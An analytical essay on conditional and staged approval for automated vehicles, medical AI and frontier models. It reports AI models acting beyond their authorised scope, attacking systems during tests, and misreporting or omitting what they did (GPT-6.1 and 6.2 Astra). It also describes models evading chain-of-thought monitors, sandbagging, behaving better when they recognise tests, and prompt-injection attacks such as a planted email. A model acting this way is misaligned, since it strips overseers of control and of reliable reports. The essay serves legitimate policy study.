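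In this case, the car stopped as it should have, and a remote worker then gave it the wrong answer. The software update alone could not prevent that error, so the repair also had to cover the remote staff, their view of the scene and how much their answer could influence the car. A regulator that defined the repair as installing new software would have considered it complete in November, but a test of whether cars still passed stopped buses would have shown that it was not.

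Another Waymo car passed an Austin school bus on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Most of the violations NHTSA knew of had occurred after Waymo said it had finished the repair, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Austin had documented 19 violations and Atlanta's schools had documented six. Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

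That record is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than eight months without a failure would be. Schools were closed for part of the period, and a citation requires somebody to record the violation and pursue it. The number of stopped school buses that Waymo's cars met is also missing. If they met 3,000 and illegally passed none, the true violation rate would probably be below 1 in 1,000, but if they met only 30, it could still be as high as 1 in 10.

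Waymo may also be right that it does better than human drivers, five of whom passed the same bus on 12 January. But Waymo can retrain its remote staff and change every car at once, so a regulator can reasonably expect it to eliminate an error that individual drivers will keep making. The district's request would also have stopped the cars for only a few hours on school days.

California's DMV could have ordered such a limit, because its rules allow it to reduce a company's operating hours. Its power to suspend vehicles under an open recall might have been less useful, because Waymo had updated its cars three weeks before filing the recall and could have argued that no recall remained open. In Texas, the people who had the best evidence of the fault could only pass it on, because the school district had no power to order either measure and state law prevented the city from regulating automated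 vehicles.

### What the crash rates show

Waymo defends its continued operation partly by citing its crash record. Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) reports the company's claim that its cars have twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers do. This matches a 2025 study by Waymo's own researchers, which covered 56.7 million miles without a human driver up to January of that year and found 92 per cent fewer pedestrian injury crashes than expected from human drivers in the same cities.

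Waymo's cars have driven enough miles to make it credible that they have a substantially lower rate of ordinary injury crashes than human drivers. The size of the difference is less certain because the researchers compared Waymo's reports with police records, which miss many minor crashes, and had to estimate how many were missing. They also had to adjust for differences in the streets that Waymo's cars and human drivers use.

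The 56.7 million miles driven were too few to show whether the automated vehicles had a lower death rate than human drivers. At the average American rate, human drivers would have caused less than one death over that distance. Even with no deaths, an automated fleet would need to drive about 240 million miles to show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate was below that average.

A low crash rate is also weak evidence about the school bus fault. Any of the 25 violations documented in Austin and Atlanta could have been dangerous without injuring anyone, and injury statistics don't include near misses with children, so NHTSA had to count the violations themselves. It is separately investigating a Waymo car that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026. An excellent average safety record can justify letting a service continue without justifying every part of its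 operation, such as driving past schools at drop-off time.

### Federal and British vehicle rules

The federal government does not issue permits like California's. American manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA can investigate and order a recall if it finds an unreasonable risk. A vehicle that doesn't meet a standard, for example because it has no steering wheel, needs an exemption. The main exemption route has long limited a manufacturer to 2,500 such vehicles a year. The cap restricts exposure but does not apply to companies that install their technology in ordinary cars, as Waymo has done.

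The United Kingdom has chosen to approve automated vehicles before they are used. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government will authorise vehicles that can drive themselves legally and at least as safely as careful and competent human drivers. This standard is higher than that of the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or texting. Each authorised vehicle must have a company responsible for how it drives. The Act also makes it a crime for that company to withhold safety information or provide false information about safety, which addresses the problem the DMV had with Cruise.

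Britain is introducing both the law and the vehicles in stages. In 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027. It planned to allow small commercial pilots of driverless taxis and buses from spring 2026 under a separate permit scheme.

### Approving future changes to medical AI

Medical regulators have to decide what to do when a company changes its software after approval, a question that California leaves open. An AI tool may need frequent retraining, and a full review of each version could delay improvements by months. Without any review, the product could gradually become different from the one that was approved.

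The FDA's answer is the predetermined change control plan. Congress gave it a legal basis in December 2022, in the same Act that reformed accelerated approval. A company submits the plan with its application, and the plan has three parts:

1. a description of each change the company expects to make
2. a protocol for making and testing each change, including the results that would count as acceptable
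3. an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together

If the FDA approves the plan, the company may make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol.

Suppose a tool finds suspicious spots on chest scans and detects 92 per cent of them. Its plan allows the company to retrain it on new scans from the same type of machine. Before releasing each version under the plan, the company must show, on a fixed set of scans never used for training, that the tool still detects at least 92 per cent of the spots and raises no more false alarms than before. The plan doesn't cover changes that would have the tool read children's scans or recommend treatment.

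A change outside the plan falls under the normal rules. If it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, the company needs a new FDA decision before selling the altered product. Selling it without one is illegal, and the agency can take enforcement action. As with California's permits, the company makes the first judgement about whether a change needs a new decision from the regulator.

A change plan is a poor way to get a product with a known fault approved, because the original version must be safe and effective without the promised update. The plan is more useful for getting a tested repair to patients quickly, if the company foresaw that kind of repair.

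Britain has not yet written these plans into law, according to the *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) from the MHRA, the UK medicines and medical devices regulator. Manufacturers must instead judge whether each update is significant enough to need reassessment, using guidance that the regulator describes as fragmented and dated.

### What the AI Airlock found

The AI Airlock is a programme in which the MHRA works with companies to test how its rules apply to their products. Phase 2 ran from April 2025 to March 2026 and took seven products from 51 applications. Two were for reading tissue slides, one was for skin lesions and one was for inherited eye disease. The others were a weight-loss assistant, a tool that summarises hospital stays, and TORTUS, which listens to consultations and drafts the doctor's notes.

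The most useful figures come from TORTUS, whose makers tested two safeguards offline and then in real consultations. One, which removed invented content, worked well in both settings. The other was meant to stop users from manipulating the system into acting outside its approved purpose. It worked offline but had no significant effect in real use, because doctors weren't trying to manipulate the system. The makers had tested this safeguard against an unusual threat and learned little about ordinary behaviour.

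Even in ordinary use, about 39 per cent of real notes contained something outside the product's intended purpose when no safeguards were active, and 20 per cent did when they were active. The safeguard against manipulation had no significant effect, so another control presumably produced most of the reduction.

Content outside a tool's intended purpose can change which rules apply, even when it is harmless. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the MHRA does not regulate voice tools intended only to transcribe or summarise consultations, or to suggest codes for a clinician to review. If such a tool starts suggesting diagnoses, it may become a medical device without anyone intending it.

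The design of Numan's weight-loss assistant could also make it a medical device. Workshop participants judged several of its features low-risk individually, but the assistant looked like a medical device once it combined clinician-reviewed test results, long-term memory and advice tailored to a patient's condition. A regulator that reviews each new feature separately would miss this, just as an authority can miss the combined effect of several minor faults on a flight crew.

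The programme also questioned the common safeguard of having a clinician check the output. TORTUS had a precision of 0.989 in real use, so roughly 1 in 90 of its positive results was wrong. Workshop participants observed that people tend to check less carefully as a product proves reliable, so they may miss the few errors that remain. The MHRA recommends treating human oversight as something that changes over a product's life, and monitoring it, for example by recording how long clinicians spend on each review.

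DeepX AI, which makes the skin lesion tool, explored whether a change control plan could let clinicians confirm fewer and fewer of the tool's results. Clinicians might rarely correct the tool because it is accurate or because they have stopped looking, so a low correction rate alone would not justify moving to the next stage of this or any other plan to reduce human checks. A company could tell the two apart by having other clinicians reread a random sample of cases without seeing the tool's answer.

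These findings are more useful for identifying problems than for measuring them. Four of the seven products were studied only in simulations, the companies designed and ran their own case studies, and the most striking figures come from a single product. The MHRA also worked closely with the companies it was studying, though the findings on TORTUS are unflattering.

### The proposed staged route in Britain

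The MHRA set up a National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025 to advise on new rules. The commission's recommendations, as summarised by HTN, include a staged authorisation pathway. A company could first supply its product to healthcare providers that had shown they were ready to use it safely. Extra risk controls would apply while the company gathered evidence from real patients to support an application for full authorisation.

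This route addresses the main lesson of TORTUS, that tests before release may not predict real use. It also limits use to places with the staff to notice errors. But results from well-prepared hospitals may not apply to others, so the last stage before full authorisation should include some ordinary ones. Hospitals may also come to depend on a product before the evidence for it is complete. The commission recommends fines for manufacturers that break the rules, which would give the MHRA an option short of withdrawing a product.

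The commission also criticised the existing route for many products, in which companies can classify their own software as Class I, the lowest risk class, and register it without an outside assessment. The commission thinks some of these products need more oversight before hospitals use them. A staged pathway would do little for safety if companies could still avoid it by choosing Class I. The recommendations are not law, and the government has not yet responded to them.

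### What the EU allows

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to meet standards in areas such as risk management, data quality, accuracy and human oversight. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against those standards. Providers carry out this assessment themselves for many standalone systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Medical AI that already needs an independent assessment as a medical device goes through a single combined procedure. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, lets the independent body that assesses the device also assess its compliance with the AI requirements.

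The Act largely leaves automated cars to EU vehicle law, which lawmakers are supposed to update with the AI requirements in mind.

The Act has its own version of a change control plan. If a system continues to learn after sale, substantial changes require a new assessment unless the provider specified them at the first one.

Article 46 is the Act's closest equivalent to conditional approval. A national authority may allow a high-risk system into use before its conformity assessment is finished, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life and health. The permission covers only that country and lasts only while the assessment continues. The authority must also conclude that the system meets the Act's requirements, so a system known not to comply does not qualify. Other member states and the Commission can object. Medical devices follow an equivalent exception in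 their own legislation, which an authority may use to protect public health or patient safety.

If a provider has reason to think that a system already on the market breaches the Act, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system. Authorities can order the same measures. They can also act against a system that complies with every requirement but still presents a risk, which resembles the separate safety finding in aircraft certification. The 2026 amendments add that if a company turns another firm's AI system into a high-risk product, the original provider must normally tell the company about "known limitations and failure modes".

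Most of these duties do not yet apply. The 2026 amendments moved the start date for standalone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028, mainly because the technical standards companies need to show compliance were not ready. Until then, medical AI in the EU remains subject to medical device law, but many standalone systems can go into use without any assessment under the Act.

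## Staged release of general-purpose AI models

In the United States and the European Union, a company can release a general-purpose AI model without a certificate from any public body. The developer usually decides which abilities would make a model too dangerous, tests for them, judges the results and chooses who may use the model. It often restricts access at first, which resembles conditional or staged approval, except that the company is both the applicant and the authority that grants approval.

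### Who does the authority's work

At least twelve companies have published rules for making these decisions, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI may not release a model at the High level until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risks. At the Critical level, safeguards must also do this during development.

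| Task | Aircraft in the United States | Models at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Set the threshold | FAA, in public regulations | OpenAI, in its own framework |
| Supply the evidence | The applicant; the FAA may add tests | OpenAI, with some outside testers |
| Judge the evidence | FAA, partly through authorised company staff | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of its own leaders |
| Give permission | FAA | OpenAI's leadership, overseen by a board committee |

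A company can change its own safety thresholds much faster than the FAA, which normally has to publish a proposed rule and invite comments first. In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules while it assessed its next model, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). New evidence can justify a quick change, but outsiders can't easily tell whether the company is responding to the evidence or to its launch plans.

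OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal duties, covers risks such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion of damage. Its risk tiers describe what a model can do, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon. They don't set a maximum frequency of harm, because how often people misuse a model depends on who tries and how hard, and that can change suddenly. Without a maximum, nobody can calculate how long a known risk can be allowed to last, which regulators do for aircraft.

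OpenAI judges its models' capabilities as cautiously as an authority would. It has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it had no direct evidence that they had but could not rule it out. It also treats the results of a single round of capability tests as a minimum estimate, because users may later find ways to get more out of the model. Its process for the final decision is weaker, because the safety advisers make their recommendation to the company's own leadership, which may reject it. In aircraft certification, the FAA can overrule the Boeing employees who make findings on its behalf.

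### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was still developing (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra met the threshold, the first OpenAI model to do so. *Path to Astra* (2026) presents OpenAI's evidence. In expert-led tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file.

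OpenAI identified two dangers: people could use Astra to attack others, and Astra could take harmful actions nobody had asked for. It delayed parts of the model's development and release while strengthening its protections, then released Astra on 3 September. Ordinary users got a version trained to refuse dangerous cyber requests, with automatic classifiers as a further check. OpenAI first gave a small group of testers access for advanced security work and planned to extend access to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

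The refusals are only a partial barrier. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of cyber requests designed to get around its restrictions, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. At Astra's rate, if attempts were independent, someone who made ten would have a 59 per cent chance of getting at least one through. The classifiers and the monitoring of suspicious accounts therefore have to stop much of the misuse that Astra does not refuse.

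#### The open fault in monitoring

Astra also had a known weakness that the access limits did not address. Developers monitor models partly by reading their chain of thought, the working text a model produces before it answers. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra was better than Sol at controlling this text and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform undetected. It could also sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed.

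OpenAI released Astra anyway, for three main reasons. Astra had mostly shown this behaviour when told to. In other tests it broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. OpenAI had also found no sign of hidden messages in the chain of thought, which suggested that evasion might be limited to tasks needing little reasoning. OpenAI added monitoring to all outside use of Astra in which the model can operate tools.

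The monitor reads the model's reasoning as well as its actions, so if Astra conceals its reasoning, the protection becomes weaker in the cases where it is needed. An aircraft reviewer would ask whether the safeguard still works when the fault occurs. To answer that, OpenAI would have to show how much harmful behaviour its monitor catches from actions alone.

#### Conflicting test results

OpenAI based a set of tests on an incident in July, when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The tests gave models very hard hacking tasks and checked whether they would try to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol did so in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none. A result of zero is stronger evidence when more tests are run. By the zero-failure bound, a model with no attempts in 30 tests could still have an attempt rate as high as 1 in 10, while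 3,000 tests would lower that limit to 1 in 1,000.

The UK government's AI Security Institute, however, found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out simulated, unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people install, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The Next Web reports that Astra carried out such attacks in 29.2 per cent of runs and Sol in 6.3 per cent, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off.

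The two results can both be right, because the tests used different tasks and a more capable model will complete more of the attacks it starts. But the British result makes it harder to accept OpenAI's description of Astra as its most aligned model to date, meaning the one that best follows human intentions. The FAA could refuse a certificate until the applicant had explained such a conflict, while the British institute could only publish its finding.

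OpenAI's leadership could relax the access limits at any time. The company said it would keep adjusting its safeguards and expand access through Daybreak, but it did not say what date or test result would trigger each step. Omitting these triggers would be a serious defect in a promise to repair something, but it matters less for a limit on use, because the public stays protected if OpenAI does nothing. In November, OpenAI released a new version of Astra with default cyber restrictions so much tighter that the model was less useful than its predecessor for permitted security work.

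### Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1

Anthropic handles a similar danger by selling one model in two configurations, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September (*System Card*, 2026). Fable is available to everyone and has extra safeguards that block certain biology and cybersecurity tasks. Mythos has safeguards that allow more of this work and is available only to vetted partners in those fields.

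The known problem is that the same skills help attackers and defenders. Splitting the model into Fable and Mythos lets Anthropic restrict the dangerous uses while keeping the others available to everyone. Fable resembles an aircraft certified with an operating limitation, and Mythos resembles one that only approved operators may fly. The comparison is imperfect because pilots seldom try to defeat an operating limitation, while some Fable users will work hard to defeat its safeguards. A user who succeeds may gain much of the capability that Anthropic reserves for Mythos partners.

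Anthropic decides who joins its trusted access programmes, so it lifts the limit for one customer at a time. It can also release a whole class of models more widely. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported in June that the company had first considered a Mythos model so disruptive that only a handful of organisations could use it, then released a public version less than three months later. The justification was that new safeguards now blocked the dangerous uses. In principle, staged approval should work this way, with better protection leading to wider use, but here the company seeking wider use also judged the protection.

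An AI developer can withdraw a model it runs on its own computers from every user at once, whereas an aircraft manufacturer relies on airlines to bring in each plane for repair. Anthropic, for example, suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after their launch and later restored it. A developer loses this advantage if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds, because people can then run it on their own machines.

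### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but announced in late September that it would not. Mint reports that the model sometimes continued a project without asking permission and used outside tools when this was unsafe, and that it failed to report accurately what it had and hadn't done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users about its work (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

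The fault was connected to an improvement in GPT-6.1, which gave up less often than earlier models when a task became difficult. But a model trained to persist may also continue when it should stop and ask. OpenAI therefore could not remove the fault without risking some of the improvement.

This was equivalent to withholding approval, and it shows that a developer can hold back its own product at real commercial cost. The announcement came the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, as Anthropic launched a competing model. OpenAI's leaders could probably have released GPT-6.1 anyway, since the company's framework allows them to reject their safety advisers' recommendations. To lift the refusal, OpenAI required better results on scope and honesty, but Jain's published remarks give no figure for either. OpenAI kept the underlying model for further training, according to Asianet Newsable's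 *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*.

On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, days before Anthropic was due to list its shares (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026)). The new model also reached the Critical cyber level and was OpenAI's first public model at the High level for self-improvement, the ability to help build better AI systems.

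One of the problems that had stopped GPT-6.1 was still partly unresolved in GPT-6.2. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), OpenAI's safety document records that GPT-6.2 more often omits obstacles it met from reports on its work. In early tests, it also resisted attempts to bypass its rules less well than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI adjusted the model's refusals and said it was investigating the omissions.

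Leaving out an obstacle may be much less serious than misreporting an action, and GPT-6.2 may have improved a great deal on the shelved version. But without a published pass mark, outsiders can't tell whether the model met the standard or the standard changed. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and a good test result is weaker evidence if a model behaves better under test than in use.

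### How competition enters the rules

Boeing and Airbus must both follow FAA rules, so neither loses customers to the other by complying. An AI developer that sets its own rule can lose customers to competitors that don't follow it, and companies have acknowledged this disadvantage in their policies.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires as models become more capable. The company had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that, under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI had made a related change in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable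 safeguards.

A careful company that stops alone may only hand the lead to a less careful one, which is the argument for such clauses. But the clauses fail when several companies adopt them. Suppose two developers are a month apart and both have inadequate safeguards. Neither has a significant lead, so neither has to pause, even if each would gladly pause if the other did. The pledge applies less often as the race gets closer, which is also when the temptation to cut corners is greatest.

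Companies do sometimes pause work on their own. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI halted some work on its models in August, days after Anthropic insisted its own safety measures were good enough for it to continue. Both were preparing to sell shares to the public. In September the heads of both companies called for the industry to slow down together, and Anthropic later delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks.

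By December the two companies were proposing rules for all AI developers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, presented ideas for legislation, and a few hours later OpenAI proposed common limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A developer would have to prove that its safeguards were adequate before crossing each limit. The test for the first limit would focus on whether people could still monitor the model, which had become harder with Astra.

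OpenAI's proposal needs a measure of capability that every company can use. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text, together with other tests. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures, because those figures come from its internal code. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits. Without an enforcer, each company would again have to trust its rivals to obey them.

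### Safety cases before training

Aircraft certification assumes that the public is safe until the authority approves the aircraft for service. That assumption is weaker for AI, because a model can act on the outside world while it is still being trained or tested. The Hugging Face attack happened during a test, and on 20 September another OpenAI model reached a public chatbot during a training run that was supposed to be offline.

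Eight days later OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any large run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, the kind of structured argument that California requires for automated vehicles. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls this an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities appear unpredictably as models grow. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already argued that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

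A safety case starts with a claim and breaks it into smaller ones that evidence can support or refute. For a training run, the main claim might be that the model will not harm anyone outside the company. It could rest on three others:

1. The model cannot reach the internet.
2. If it does, monitoring will notice quickly.
3. Once monitoring raises an alarm, staff can stop the run before any harm occurs.

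The September incident would have tested all three claims. The first was false, because the model exploited a badly configured part of the network. The second was largely supported, since the alarm came after 15 minutes. But the run continued for roughly another two and a half hours, which casts doubt on the third. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

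OpenAI has since built a system called Control Room, which can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That is a large improvement in one step, but the 35 seconds don't include the time staff take to read an alarm, decide that it is real and give the order, which may have accounted for most of the delay. A good safety case would also require evidence of how long this takes, such as results from unannounced drills.

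IT之家 reports that by November OpenAI was using a safety-case process throughout training and had said it would slow releases. The process will probably help engineers find gaps, but its value to the public depends on who can reject a safety case. In the UK EPR assessment, an outside regulator could reject the companies' assumption about leaking pipes, whereas at OpenAI, staff write the safety cases and the leadership decides whether they are good enough.

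### Who outside the companies can intervene

The main laws on general-purpose models allow release without a public body first finding the model acceptable, so they do not amount to certification. They work more like the rules for aircraft already in service, where the authority has to justify intervening.

The European Commission has the strongest powers. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, protect them against theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to test it, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But a developer doesn't need the Commission's permission to release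 a model, and the Commission can require new safeguards against a systemic risk only if it has a serious and substantiated concern about that risk.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act holds large developers to their own safety rules. They must publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents, and the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. This improves on voluntary promises by making them enforceable. But each developer writes its own framework and can change it as long as it publishes the change and its reasons, so a company can comply by setting a low standard and meeting it.

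Two other California bills concern outside assessors. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, came closest to certification. Private bodies approved by the state would have certified developers, who would have gained some protection against lawsuits in return. Certification would have been voluntary, so a developer could have released a model without it. AB 1405, in its 2025 form, would have required AI auditors to register with the state and meet standards of conduct. Such rules make audits more trustworthy but don't give auditors the power to stop a release.

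The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary and has no legal force. The companies agreed to independent assessments of their safety controls, and OpenAI has since given four organisations access to its internal systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. The assessors can see training data and unreleased models, which is more access than most outsiders have had. They have no veto in ITPro's account, but their findings could embarrass the company into delaying a release.

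The American government has also influenced a release without using formal power. OpenAI first previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The wider launch followed about two weeks later, and the White House said no formal approval had been necessary, according to AInauten's *OpenAI launches new system the Trump administration initially put on a leash*, a news aggregator's summary. The staged release had no published test for reaching the second stage, and the next developer has no obligation to agree to the same request.

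Courts could impose a stricter check. Florida's attorney general has asked a judge to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety verification, Asianet Newsable reports. In November California also sued the company, citing 80 incidents that it said showed a "loss of control". The order Florida wants would come closer to certification than any of the laws, because OpenAI would need outside approval before each release. But it would cover only OpenAI, and the judge would have to decide what the verifiers should test and what counts as a pass.

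## Whether conditional approval suits AI systems

If an authority had to approve a general-purpose model before release, it would face faults that developers can't yet remove. It could refuse approval, or let the model into use on stated terms. Such terms protect people only if six premises hold:

1. Engineers understand what triggers the failure.
2. Evidence limits how often it could happen and how much harm it could do.
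3. A limit on use reduces exposure.
4. Somebody notices failures and reports them.
5. The authority can withdraw permission in practice.
6. A repair is likely by a known date.

The electric ferry from the first section meets all six conditions. Its monitor fails only in frost, tests can bound the error rate, and a temperature limit keeps passengers away from the danger. The operator reports false readings, the ferry can go back to carrying cargo, and the company can buy a better monitor.

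### Three ways AI models fail

Language models sometimes make up information and present it as fact, which developers often call hallucination. For example, a tool that drafts a doctor's notes might record an allergy that the patient never mentioned.

In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, and the model follows them. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the centre published in December 2025. A job applicant's CV contains hidden text telling a recruiter's AI system to approve it for interview.

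A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. It might refuse to delete a client's files during an evaluation but delete them in real use. This can happen without any plan to deceive, because training can reward good behaviour mainly in situations that resemble tests.

### Triggers and failure rates

A model is more likely to fabricate an answer when it lacks the information it needs, but nobody can draw a line like the ferry's 3°C between safe questions and unsafe ones. The FDA discussed this problem in a paper, announced in August 2026, on medical devices that use generative AI. The paper describes testing every input such a device might receive as impractical, according to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

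The cause of prompt injection is much clearer. A language model predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, and has no built-in boundary between its developer's instructions and a stranger's document. In aviation, finding the cause of a fault usually helps engineers list its triggers. Knowing the cause of prompt injection instead makes it clear that engineers can't list every trigger, because an attacker can rephrase the same instruction in endless ways. David C therefore warns against relying on filters that block known phrases.

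With test recognition, the trigger is any sign of a test, such as an invented company name or a suspiciously convenient password file. Developers can remove the signs they know about, but a more capable model may detect others.

The three faults also differ in what a clean test record can show. If a developer runs 10,000 trials without a failure, the zero-failure bound implies that the failure rate is probably below 3 in 10,000 for inputs like those tested. This bound is useful for fabricated answers if the trials are a fair sample of real work. A hospital that drafts 1,000 notes a day could then expect at most about two notes with fabrications each week.

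The same 10,000 trials give no information about inputs an attacker chooses. If one wording in a billion works, random testing will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a search for such wordings. Atlas is a web browser in which a model can click and type on the user's behalf. OpenAI trained a second model to attack the first. The second model could try an idea in a simulator, read the first model's reasoning and revise the idea. It found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports. In one attack, it planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the first model read the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

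Adversarial testing finds faults that random trials miss, but it doesn't produce a failure rate. The number of successful attacks depends on how long and how cleverly the attacker searches, and the next attacker may search harder.

Test recognition weakens the evidence about every other fault. If a model recognised 9,000 of the 10,000 trials and behaved better in those, only the other 1,000 would count, and the bound would rise to 3 in 1,000. In practice, developers don't know which trials to exclude. They can look for mentions of testing in the model's working text, but Astra can control that text, so a lack of mentions is less reassuring. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) quotes Nat Purser, whose organisation supports compulsory audits of AI developers, making a similar point about newer models: "It's getting harder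 to understand why they're doing what they're doing."

### Limits on use

An authority can bound the severity of prompt injection even if it can't bound the frequency. David C advises developers to assume that an attacker who controls the model can do anything its tools allow. A model that can only read public web pages and write a summary can do limited harm, whatever text it reads, while one that can send money can do much more.

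This suggests a rule that David C takes from an online discussion. When a model reads material from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant would lose access to the user's bank account while reading a stranger's email, for example. Ordinary software outside the model has to enforce the rule. A written instruction to ignore suspicious requests is a much weaker limit, because prompt injection works by overriding instructions.

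Such limits remove much of what makes these products useful. OpenAI sells Atlas as a browser that can work across a user's accounts, so it recommends but doesn't require that users stay logged out when a task doesn't need an account. It also tells them to check confirmation requests carefully and to give narrow instructions. Like the 737 anti-ice limit, this advice depends on people remembering to follow it.

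The natural limit for fabricated answers is to use the model only where somebody can check its output against a source. The FDA's discussion paper ranks risk in a related way, by how much the device does on its own and how serious the consequences of relying on a wrong output would be. But the British medical trials described earlier suggest that people check less carefully as a tool proves reliable, so the limit would protect patients less as errors become rarer.

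Restricting a model's tools also helps if the model behaves worse in deployment than in tests. A model that can't access a payment system can't misuse it, so the authority can rely on this restriction without trusting the model's test results.

### Noticing and reporting failures

People often ask a model something because they don't know the answer, so they can't easily spot a fabrication. The FDA warns in its paper that fabrications can look entirely credible. To find out how often fabrications occur, a hospital has to check a sample of outputs against the original records.

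The victim of a prompt injection may notice a missing out-of-office reply but not a tax document that the agent forwarded to a stranger. David C recommends logging what the model reads and writes and which tools it uses. Failed attempts to use a tool may show that an attacker is still refining an attack.

Regulators have limited means of collecting such reports. Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (2025) reports that the FDA can require a manufacturer to gather data on a medical device already on sale, but has acknowledged that its authority to do so is limited and that it lacks the resources to do much more. For general-purpose models, one proposed American law, the FRONTIER Act, would create a federal official to receive reports of critical safety incidents. According to a summary from the office of its sponsor, Rep. Trahan (2026), these include cases where a model,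 outside a designed test, deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The definition would cover the worst consequences of a model recognizing tests, but not a fabricated drug dose that harmed one patient.

### Withdrawing permission

A developer can quickly switch off a model it hosts, as happened in June 2026 after the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reports that the order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's non-citizen employees. According to The Free Press Journal, the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The government lifted the restrictions about three weeks later (Sobhan, 2026,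 *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

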